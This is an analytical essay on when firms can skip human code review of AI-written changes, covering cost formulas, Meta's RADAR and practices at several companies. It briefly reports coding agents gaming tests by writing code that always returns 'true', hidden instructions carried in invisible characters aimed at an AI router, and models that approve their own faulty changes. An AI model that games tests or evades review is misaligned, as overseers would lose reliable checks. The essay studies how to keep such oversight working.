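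Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, designed a similar rule for automated tests at Microsoft. Their program, THEO, skips a test when running it should cost more than skipping it:

cost of running = machine time + P(false alarm) × cost of an inspection

cost of skipping = P(defect found) × cost per engineer-hour × hours of delay × engineers affected.

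They put machine time at $0.03 a minute, an inspection at $9.60 and an engineer-hour of disruption at $4.20. At those rates, a ten-minute test that raised four false alarms and found seven defects in its last 100 runs costs $0.30 + 0.04 × $9.60 = $0.68 to run. Skipping it costs 0.07 × $4.20 = $0.29 for each engineer-hour a missed defect would disrupt, so the test pays if a missed defect would disrupt more than about 2.3 engineer-hours of work.

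In a simulation of 11 months of work on Windows, THEO skipped 40.6 percent of test runs. Only 0.2 percent of defects were missed because a test was skipped, and none of those reached the main branch. But THEO only postpones tests. Every test still runs on every change at least once before release. A firm that exempts some changes from review altogether has no later check of that kind, so it can't expect equally good results.

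### A text edit and a payment change

Suppose one change rewords a shop's help page and another changes how the shop charges cards. All the figures here are invented: reviewers are paid $60 an hour, and a change waits two hours for review.

| | Text edit | Payment change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault (p) | 2% | 5% |
| Chance the reviewer catches it (s) | 50% | 60% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $50 | $20,000 |
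| Expected saving (p × s × L) | $0.50 | $600 |
| Reviewer's time (c) | $5 | $30 |
| Delay (D) | $2 | $20 |
| Net value of review | −$6.50 | +$550 |

The loss matters most. Reviewing the text edit would save $200 with the payment change's loss, but only $1.25 with the payment change's fault rate or $0.60 with its catch rate, both far below the $7 cost. Reviewing the payment change would save only $1.50 with the text edit's loss, but at least $240 with the text edit's fault rate or catch rate.

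Fault and catch rates rarely differ between kinds of changes by more than a factor of ten or so, while losses can differ by a factor of thousands. A firm should therefore sort changes first by how much damage a fault could do, and a rough estimate is enough. For example, reviewing the text edit would save money only if a typical fault cost more than $7 ÷ (0.02 × 0.50) = $700, and a misworded help page seldom costs that much.

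A high cost of delay can also reverse the decision. If the payment change repairs a checkout failure that loses $1,000 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $2,000, and the firm should release the repair and review it right afterward. An hour of delay can also cost more when a rival is about to launch the same feature.

The delay from a review should include the time it adds for other changes in the queue. When 95 changes a day reach an approver who can handle 100, each takes a fifth of a day, for a total of 19 working days. Exempting one text edit a day leaves 94 changes at a sixth of a day each, or 15.7 days. That saves 3.3 working days, or about 27 hours. At $1 an hour, the delay from reviewing the edit therefore costs $27, compared with $2 if only the edit's own delay is counted. When 70 changes arrive a day, exempting one saves less than an hour.

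*Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes what looks like this effect at Assembled, a software company that built an automated reviewer to approve low-risk changes. Throughput of large changes rose 3.5 times, although the reviewer generally did not approve those. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may have other causes.

Review by an agent can save more than it costs even when review by a person would not. The Claude reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested caught about 41 percent of faulty patches and rejected 8.6 percent of sound ones, and an Opus review cost about $0.09. At those rates, reviewing the text edit saves $0.41. The total cost is $0.51, more than the review saves, if a person spends five minutes on each false rejection, but only $0.17 if the writing agent handles false rejections for $1 each.

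### How Meta sorts its changes

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a system called RADAR to decide which changes can merge without a person's review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain why the company built it. In one year, changes per developer rose 51 percent and the lines in each human-merged change rose 106 percent, while the share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell. RADAR works as follows:

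1. It checks who or what wrote the change. A script that always makes the same transformation needs approval only once, and its changes then skip steps 3 and 4. Meta's coding agent works from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for one kind of task. A runbook qualifies after 60 days with no production incidents (faults that disrupt a live service), few reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) and few rejections by people. It also has a daily limit, which can be as high as 2,000 changes. Human authors need a suitable role and an on-call rotation.

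2. It excludes sensitive code. People must still review human-written changes to open-source code and to code under SOX, the US law on financial reporting controls. The same exclusions apply to AI-written changes.

3. A model scores the risk. Meta (2025) describes this model as a version of its Llama language model, trained further to predict whether a change will cause an incident. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5 percent. An AI-written change must be among the safest 20 percent, or the safest 50 percent if its runbook has a strong record. Each organization within Meta can set its own limits, and one has in effect turned the score off for automated changes.

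4. A language model reads the change and looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a logic error. It can approve only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

5. Deterministic checks, such as automated tests, must pass.

6. An AI-written change that passes everything merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge at once and get a review afterward, or no review at all if the change meets stricter criteria. Changes that fail any step go to a human reviewer.

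### RADAR's results

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62 percent. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

These rates don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR selected low-risk changes in advance. Selection alone can produce a large gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90 percent then contain the other 40 percent, and their incident rate relative to the flagged changes is

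(0.40 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.60 ÷ 0.10) = 0.074,

or about one fourteenth, before any automated review. RADAR's other filters probably widen the gap.

The fractions may also be too low because they are based on reverts and incidents per change reviewed rather than per change merged. If the 38 percent that RADAR didn't merge were never merged, and the rates for other changes include only merged ones, the true fractions are about 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate just over half.

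According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That supports skipping human review for these changes, although the experts judged in hindsight and the paper does not describe their method.

Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Adams and colleagues say that this increased automation without reducing safety, but they give no earlier approval rate to compare with the 60.3 percent afterward, and their safety figures cover all reviewed changes together. To judge the decision, Meta would need the incident rate for only the newly admitted changes, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, because it could be much higher than the average.

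Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", compared with changes that people reviewed. This is impossible, since no time can fall by more than 100 percent. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes the figure to mean 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70 percent. If human-reviewed changes instead took 330 percent longer than RADAR's, they took 4.3 times as long, and the reduction is about 77 percent.

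Median review wall time, which includes the wait for review and the review itself, fell by 35 percent. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and the paper doesn't fully specify its statistical model, so part of both reductions may have occurred because the changes were simple.

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, which makes tools for building websites, uses a model to label each change high or low risk for about $0.05. A person must review high-risk changes, but review of low-risk changes is optional. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that were reviewed. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19 percent of the time. Developers could also have requested review for the changes that worried them, which would make the reviewed group riskier.

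Low-risk changes that skipped review merged in a median of 0.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. Large high-risk changes also got their first review sooner, in 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. However, the one rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the model had labeled high risk and a person had approved.

### Fixes after merging

Teams often repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert, so revert rates miss many escaped defects. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted such repairs in popular GitHub projects, using agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. For each merged change, they looked for candidate repairs, meaning fixes within the next 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. They found candidates for 22.9 percent of 4,505 agent changes. A language model, which they checked against human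 labels, then judged whether each candidate repaired something the earlier change had introduced.

By that test, 4.5 percent of agent changes needed a fix, or 4.1 percent after allowing for the model's errors. Half of the fixes came within the first week. A firm that counted every later fix to the same file would have overestimated the number of changes that needed one about fivefold.

Over the same period, 3.7 percent of agents' changes had a verified fix, compared with 2.3 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95 percent interval, 1.10 to 2.39). The agents may have had different tasks from the people, and newer agents may do better.

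Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their rates as minimums, because they miss repairs in other files, repairs after 30 days and repairs inside changes with another label. They also miss faults that nobody noticed. Even so, 4.1 percent is a useful starting value of p for a second reviewer, since these faults had already passed whatever checks the projects used. If the second reviewer catches 40 percent of them and costs $20 a change, ignoring delay, the review pays when a typical fault costs more than

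20 ÷ (0.041 × 0.40) = about $1,220.

In the study, agent changes with ten times as many commits as others in the same project had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, after accounting for the number of files. A change that took the agent many commits may therefore deserve a second reviewer even if it looks simple. Review time did not predict fixes in the same analysis.

A firm can refine these estimates with its own records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording what kind of human review each AI output received, how much AI assisted the reviewer, and whether people found each defect during review, before release or afterward. If tracking every output is too much work, a firm can track a random subset.

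### Other ways to save time

Exempting changes from human review is only one way to reduce its cost, and some of the alternatives keep separation of duties intact.

| Saving | What happens to separation of duties |
|---|---|
| Run checks in parallel | Preserved |
| Make changes smaller | Preserved if another party approves each one |
| Skip specialists with nothing to check | Preserved if another reviewer still approves |
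| Let a separate agent approve | Preserved between roles, but no second person |
| Review after merging | Given up until the review happens |
| Review a random sample | Given up for every change outside the sample |
| Make all review optional | Given up |

Parallel checks are the easiest choice because they skip nothing, but they save no reviewer time, so they can't relieve an overloaded approver.

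Smaller changes are quicker to read and easier to undo. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, argues that frequent small releases are safer because problems are easier to find and the context is still fresh. But Intercom approves over 19 percent of its changes with no human reviewer, so keeping changes small doesn't guarantee separation of duties. Splitting a large change helps only up to a point, because each part needs its own approval and a reviewer may miss a fault that appears only when the parts work together.

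Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes AI reviewers that each specialize in one area, such as database changes, and skip any change that doesn't involve it. This is a good way to reduce reviewing if the system identifies the areas correctly, since a database reviewer has nothing to check in a text edit.

Approval by a separate agent, as in RADAR, still prevents the writer from approving its own work, but it would not satisfy SLSA's two-person rule. Using an approving agent from another provider doesn't clearly help, judging by TeamBench's mixed teams. Houck notes that people also learn the code by reviewing it, a benefit that counting faults doesn't measure.

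Lopopolo's team at OpenAI went further and made human review optional. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that optional review would be irresponsible at low throughput. The policy is reasonable for a test product with a few hundred internal users, where L is small and D is large. High throughput alone wouldn't justify it for payments, because a wrong charge costs the same however fast the agents work.

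### Protecting the routing rule

An attacker who knows that text edits skip review can disguise a harmful change as a text edit, so the chance of abuse depends on the routing rule. An honest routing mistake can also let a harmful change skip review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that a high-risk change labeled low-risk could bypass rigorous review, and proposes another stage to check routing decisions.

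The writer must therefore have no control over the router. Stark describes a strict version of this at the software company Ona, where a named executive must approve any change to the routing criteria or the agent's review prompt. Replacing the AI model also counts as a material change to the policy. Vercel protects the router's input by removing invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors.

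Random sampling gives some protection against both mistakes and abuse. If a fraction f of changes would fail a review, the chance that n random reviews find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding a failure if the failure rate is 25 percent. If the rate is 2 percent, the formula requires 228 audits for the same chance. The paper therefore recommends choosing some audits by signs of risk and keeping others random so that trends stay meaningful.

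Sampling is much weaker against a single attack than against repeated ones. If reviewers read a random 10 percent of low-risk changes, one harmful change has a 90 percent chance of avoiding review. Someone who submits ten harmful changes has a 65 percent chance of having at least one reviewed, which may deter repeated thefts but not a single large theft.

The harness should draw the sample, because an agent that minimizes expected cost may not sample at all. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed figures that an AI had extracted from companies' financial statements. In almost every review, it checked either all the figures or none of them, switching near the break-even point for the costs given in the prompt. This is sensible when the error rate is known, but a reviewer that checks nothing can't discover that the rate has risen.

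### Testing the low-risk group

An experiment at Meta shows that a firm can assign extra review at random without disrupting work. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took the riskiest 5 percent of changes and randomly gave about half of them an extra reviewer and a warning before merging. Among 15,794 changes, this increased the share whose final risk score fell below the limit by 9.6 percent and the share that developers abandoned by 13 percent. Time from publication to merging rose by only 0.45 percent. The experiment didn't measure incidents, and developers may sometimes have lowered the score without making the code safer.

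A firm that exempts low-risk changes can run a similar test on them. After the router labels a change low risk, the harness sends it to full review with a fixed probability, such as 10 percent. The writer must not be able to predict which changes the harness will select. Reviewers should see the sampled changes among their ordinary work, without the low-risk label, which might make them read less carefully. A second person then checks whether each objection concerned a real fault.

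The share of sampled changes in which reviewers find a real fault estimates p × s directly, so the firm doesn't need to know either value separately. Suppose reviewers find real faults in 6 of 300 sampled changes, or 2 percent, and each review costs $7 including delay. Review then breaks even when a typical fault costs

7 ÷ 0.02 = $350.

With only six faults, the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about 0.9 to 4.3 percent, so the break-even loss could be from about $160 to $760. The firm can keep exempting these changes if faults in this group typically cost $50, but it should restore review if they cost $2,000. If they cost $400, which is within the break-even range, the firm needs a larger sample to decide.

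The firm should average the losses as well as count the faults, because one fault in a mislabeled payment change could cause a larger loss than dozens of spelling mistakes. It should also calculate results separately for each kind of change, since an overall fault rate of 2 percent might combine harmless text edits with a category that never belonged in the low-risk group.

Comparing later fixes in the sampled and exempt groups would test whether review reduces escaped defects, but this takes far more data. Detecting a drop in the escaped defect rate from 4 to 2 percent with 80 percent power needs about 1,140 changes in each group. The comparison also can't measure delay, because both groups share one queue.

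Sampling should continue after the first result, because a new writing model can alter the fault rate and a new router can alter which changes count as low risk. The count of reviews restarts with each replacement, so a firm that replaces its models every few months may need to sample more than 10 percent to collect 300 reviews before the next replacement.

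## Judging whether firms will keep paying under competition

A check is worth keeping if the loss it prevents exceeds what the firm spends on it and loses through delay. When a rival releases features sooner, each day of delay costs the firm more, so a check can stop being worth keeping even if it catches as many faults as before. Competition may also lead firms to drop checks that all of them would have been better off keeping.

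### How competition can erode a check

Suppose firms A and B sell similar software, and each decides whether to keep a human approval step. The figures are invented and are in thousands of dollars a month. Each firm earns 100 before these effects. Keeping the step costs 10. Dropping it lets more faults reach customers, which costs the firm 25 in repairs and refunds. If only one firm drops the step, it releases features sooner and takes 30 in sales from the other. Each cell gives A's profit, then B's.

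| | B keeps the step | B drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the step | 90, 90 | 60, 105 |
| A drops the step | 105, 60 | 75, 75 |

Whatever B does, A earns 15 more by dropping the step, and the same goes for B. Both therefore drop it and earn 75, although both would have earned 90 by keeping it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here when

cost of the step < the firm's own loss from faults < cost of the step + sales gained through speed,

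or 10 < 25 < 40. If faults cost the firm less than 10, both firms would earn more without the step. If they cost more than 40, neither would drop it.

Faults also harm people outside the firm. Suppose they cost each firm's customers another 20, and the law makes the firm pay. Its loss from dropping the step rises to 45:

| | B keeps the step | B drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the step | 90, 90 | 60, 85 |
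| A drops the step | 85, 60 | 55, 55 |

Now each firm earns 5 more by keeping the step, whatever the other does. A shared rule could have the same effect without liability if the expected penalty exceeded the 15 that a firm gains by dropping the step. If auditors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 30. A faster check would also work if it cut the sales won by dropping the step to less than 15.

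The gain from speed is uncertain. Chen and Stratton project what a firm could gain by speeding up review, not by dropping it. And extra output increases sales only if customers want it.

Firms may not have to bear much of the loss their customers suffer when software fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that sellers of software no person has reviewed still use the disclaimers written for software that people wrote and checked. If such software fails, it is unclear whether the engineers, the model provider or the seller is liable.

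A weakened check can also look like an efficient one. Suppose a team submits 100 changes a month, of which four are faulty. If the reviewer starts skimming and catches 30 percent of the faults instead of 60, the number that escape rises from 1.6 a month to 2.8. The team's dashboard shows faster approvals within days, but detecting this increase with 80 percent power would take about two years of records from before the skimming began and two years from after.

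Problems that code review misses can have little visible effect on later fixes. For *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026), a former engineering manager had AI agents compare about 500 merged changes from one team with 57 checks that the agents had derived from reviewers' past comments. The agents found about 700 problems, 71 percent of which neither people nor bots had raised in review. Of the 345 missed problems that the agents could trace, 20 were in lines that a later fix touched, while about 17 would be expected at the rate for other new code.

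Cate followed each change for at most 42 days, and many of the problems concerned style or missing tests. The missed problems may have been harmless, or their damage may have been slow to appear, and a manager who watched only bug fixes couldn't tell which.

### Why firms might keep paying

A firm can lose far more from shipping a fault than it spends on review. A broken checkout page loses the shop sales at once, and customers know whom to blame, but a leaked address mostly harms the customer and may go unnoticed for months. Competition is therefore likely to make firms cut security checks sooner than reliability checks.

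Many business customers and their auditors also ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's controls. Intercom consulted its auditors before it expanded approval by agents. Rewind brought in its head of compliance at the start and listed 13 ways its reviewing agent could fail. Rewind advises doing this work first, saying that most teams underinvest in it and that it is what will stop them.

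However, auditors may not stop a firm from gradually weakening its controls. They mainly test whether the controls meet broad criteria and whether staff follow them, so a firm can rewrite a control to require less and still pass.

The third reason is that checking by agents is cheap and may be getting cheaper. Vercel pays about $51 a week to sort the changes in its largest codebase by risk. Rewind's reviews average about $0.73 per change, though reviewing a large change can cost more than $12. A follow-up review that only checks whether the author fixed the problems found earlier costs about a tenth as much as a full one.

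Some evidence suggests that newer models give better value. Based on figures from Yang, Yang and colleagues' test of security reviews, the cost per flaw found fell about 41 percent, from $1.33 with GPT-5.6 sol to $0.79 with its successor, GPT-6 sol. But one pair of models doesn't establish a trend, and Grok 4.6 cost about five times as much as GPT-6 sol for a similar share of flaws.

Human attention doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review* that people read no faster than they did before agents. At the invented wage of $60 an hour, a 20-minute approval costs $20, as much as 27 of Rewind's reviews. If the price of agents halved, the cost of one agent review plus one human approval would fall by less than 2 percent, from $20.73 to $20.37. Competition should therefore put much more pressure on human approval than on checks by agents.

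### Companies that dropped human review

The most complete public case is a three-engineer team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) lists two of the team's rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. The team first relied on tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true."

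The team then wrote scenarios, which describe what a user would do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. Agents test the software on these scenarios, using working replicas of services such as Slack and Jira. A model judges what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user. According to Stanford Law School, the team hides the scenarios from the agents that write the code, which keeps some separation between writing and checking. But because the judge is also a model, it may miss the same problems they do.

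McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, which would buy almost 17 hours of human work at $60 an hour, so this team didn't drop review to save money on tokens. Some of that spending pays for writing code. The account gives no defect rate, so it doesn't show whether the scenarios catch as many faults as reviewers would.

Other companies have dropped human approval only for some changes:

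| Company | Share approved with no human reviewer | What the agent may not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 58 percent in its largest codebase | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure |
| Intercom | Over 19 percent | Large changes |
| Rewind | About 40 percent in the first two weeks of data | Authentication, secrets, encryption, infrastructure and the approval rules |

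All three cite pressure to move faster, as the case for erosion predicts. At Vercel, changes took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Intercom's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling research and development productivity within a year, and the company then identified review as one of its biggest bottlenecks.

Vercel also had reason to think its old check was weak. It found that people approved more than half of its changes without a comment, and 18 percent in under five minutes. After it exempted low-risk changes, the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. If those concerns were valid, Vercel moved human attention to where it did more good. Before the trial, it also set the revert and rollback rates at which it would stop, which a firm drifting away from review would be unlikely to do.

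Intercom's evidence is weaker. It compares revert rates by who wrote the backend code (0.53 percent for AI, 5.39 percent for people), not by who approved it, and people may have had the harder tasks. Intercom also discusses a goal of having AI approve more than half of its changes. It says the aim is to remove a bottleneck that would push people into careless approvals, but a team could meet such a goal by making the agent more lenient.

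Customer.io, a marketing software company, reports that AI approved 500 changes without a production incident and that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes (Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*). With a sample of 500, the true incident rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. A company whose agent had approved a change that caused a serious incident would also be less likely to publish its results.

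Rootly, which sells software for managing outages, moved its main safety check to after code is merged. According to InfoQ (2026), it releases each significant feature switched off, then turns it on for its own team, then a few customers, then 10 percent of customers and finally everyone. This limits how many people a fault can harm, but it separates duties only if someone other than the code's writer decides when to widen the release.

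Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents are now so capable that software no longer needs human review as a quality gate. If so, dropping human review doesn't erode a needed safeguard. But in Cuadron and Gupta's test, the best reviewing agent accepted 77 percent of the faulty changes, so agents can't yet catch most of the faults a capable writer misses. People might do no better, and a fair comparison would test both on the same faults.

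### Companies that added checks

Amazon tightened its approval rules after two outages of its store in March 2026, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents. The first outage, on March 2, lost 120,000 orders. The second, three days later, lost 6.3 million after someone released a change without the formal documentation and approval. Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems.

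The reset shows how large a firm's own losses can be. If each lost order cost Amazon $2 in profit (an invented figure), the second outage cost $12.6 million, enough to pay for 630,000 approvals at $20 each. Some of those customers presumably ordered later, which would make the loss smaller. The outage happened because an existing check was skipped, so enforcing that check might have been enough.

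The extent of AI's role in the outages is disputed. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal page, and none involved AI-written code.

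Amazon denies setting new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, which is consistent with the reset because the reset applied to critical systems, however engineers wrote the code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a memo in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" in the most critical parts of the store. Because Amazon called the measures temporary, the reset is only weak evidence that large losses make firms accept checks that slow their work. It would be stronger evidence if Amazon kept requiring two reviewers after the 90 days.

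Other companies have added checks by agents. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes a ten-stage review pipeline at A Place for Mom, a service that helps families find care for older relatives. Over ten months, the team opened 3,478 pull requests and merged 81 percent of them. Datadog, which handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, uses an agent that looks only for faults likely to cause an outage. These examples come from a preview of conference talks, so they may not be typical.

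### Who reviews code at the AI developers

AI developers face intense competition and have the best access to coding agents, so their own practice may show where other firms are heading.

OpenAI tells customers that engineers should delegate the first review to an agent but "own the final review and merge process." However, human review is optional on the OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes. There, Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until they all approve. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog says that an automated reviewer checks every pull request in the company, because OpenAI can't assume that code-writing systems are trustworthy.

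At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change before it can merge, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs had passed all the existing checks, so catching a third is a real gain, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic also calls human code review a growing bottleneck, so people are still part of the process (GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*).

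A team at Google Cloud found that developers who faced a constant stream of small approval requests began to click "Approve" by reflex. The team responded by limiting when requests could reach people. Meta's RADAR, described earlier, merges low-risk changes without human review but still sends code that affects financial reporting to a person.

Human review is visibly under pressure at all four companies, and agents now do some of the reviewing at three of them. Whether this preserves separation of duties depends on how the reviewer is independent of the agent that wrote the code. Codex reviews code that Codex wrote, and Claude does the same with its own. The reviewer may have separate permissions and context, but its model comes from the same developer. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, several models accepted more of their own faulty changes than of those made by other models.

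### Approval from outside the team

Firms were questioning slow approvals before agents could write code. DORA's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that organizations were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers in software delivery if they required formal approval from someone outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that approves releases). It found no evidence that these approvals were associated with fewer failed changes.

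This finding came from a survey, and organizations with fragile software may have been more likely to set up such boards. It also isn't evidence against separation of duties, because DORA still recommended that a colleague review and approve each change during development, with automated tests to catch problems early. The finding does suggest that an approver who knows little about the code adds delay without catching much.

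Later editions focused more on review within the team and on AI. In 2023, DORA reported that teams with faster code reviews had 50 percent higher delivery performance. In 2024, it estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 3.1 percent faster reviews but 7.2 percent lower delivery stability. By 2025, more AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. These are also correlations, but they are a reason to measure escaped defects whenever approvals speed up.

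### Obligations from outside the firm

Laws, contracts and public pledges can stop firms from dropping a check when rivals do. Few specify whether an AI agent can be the second party in that check.

| Obligation | Force | Are separate parties required? | Can an agent be one of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (financial reporting) | Law | Usually, but alternatives are possible | Not stated |
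| PCI DSS (payment cards) | Contract | Yes for manual code review, and between production and development roles | Probably as an automated review |
| SOC 2 | Customer demand | Not by name | Unsettled |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes, for oversight of AI models | Not as a board member |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) requires managers of US-listed companies to assess their companies' controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also attest to those controls. The act doesn't mention code review. Under the COSO framework, which most companies use, managers should separate incompatible duties or, where that isn't practical, use another control. An auditor could therefore accept an agent as the reviewer of billing code or insist on a person.

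The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers businesses that handle card data. When people review custom code by hand, version 4.0.1 requires a reviewer other than the author and management approval before release. These requirements don't apply to automated review, which the standard also allows, and a reviewing agent would probably count as automated. But the standard separately requires documented approval of changes by authorized parties, so a firm would still have to justify giving an agent that authority.

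Companies read the SOC 2 criteria differently. Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a consistent, documented process for approving changes, not necessarily review by a person. Rewind is stricter about agent-written changes. Its agent may approve them, but only a person may merge them, and that person becomes accountable for the change. GitHub, which sells code review tools, took the broader view early. Its *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development* (2023) said that review supports separation of duties and that the reviewer could be "human or AI-powered."

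Practice is still unsettled. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance software company Vanta, RK asked whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit with no human approver for some changes, and what evidence the auditor had wanted.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which applies to AI models rather than to individual code changes. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

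According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

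The accord calls for separate parties. The committee must consist of people, at least at the many large US companies governed by Delaware law, which requires directors to be natural persons. The auditor could use agents, but a company's own agent wouldn't be independent or external. Even so, a company could meet every deadline while agents wrote and approved all of its code.

In the two-firm example, a shared rule worked only if a firm that broke it lost more than the 15 it gained. The accord creates no legal requirement, though President Trump called it morally binding, so the main penalty for breaking it is damage to a company's reputation. The accord could still help by making checks more visible. Rivals can see each other's releases but not each other's reviews, and a company is more likely to keep a burdensome check if it can verify that its competitors do too. Companies that didn't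 sign can still skip the checks.

### What would count as erosion

Erosion means that competition leads a firm to weaken a check that still prevents more loss than it costs, including losses to other people. Less human review isn't enough to show this, because each sign of erosion also has an innocent explanation:

| What a firm observes | Evidence of erosion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
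| Fewer changes get an independent review | The exempt changes are as risky as before | The firm exempts only changes that rarely cause harm |
| Approvals get faster | Reviewers catch fewer planted faults | Drafts or review tools have improved |
| The firm exempts more kinds of changes | It has no fault data for the new kinds | Random samples of them contained few faults |
| More releases go ahead despite a blocking finding | This happens mostly near deadlines or rivals' launches | The scanner raises more false alarms |
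| A temporary check ends | Faults are as frequent as when it began | The firm has fixed the cause |

Figures on unreviewed merges disagree. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' changes merged without human review fell sharply in public projects. Osmani cites data from the vendor Faros AI in which merges with no review rose 31.3 percent as teams moved from low to high AI use. Osmani argues that nobody chose this, because reviewers couldn't keep up. If so, review can erode without any decision an auditor could find. Data on security tools don't settle the matter either, since they show which firms own scanners but not whether those firms let a finding delay a release.

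Three kinds of evidence are missing. No company discussed here has published how many planted faults its reviewers caught before and after it adopted agents. The companies that describe their policies report their own losses, if any, but not their customers' losses from faults. No study cited here has linked a change in checking to a competitor's actions.

Firms adopt agents at different times, so researchers could study competition by comparing firms whose main rivals had just adopted agents with similar firms whose rivals had not. If competition weakens checks, the first group should start approving changes faster and catching fewer planted faults, even at firms whose own use of agents hasn't changed. Records like those Chen and Stratton used already contain approval times. Catch rates would have to come from firms that planted faults throughout the period, with the same mix of easy and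 hard ones each time.
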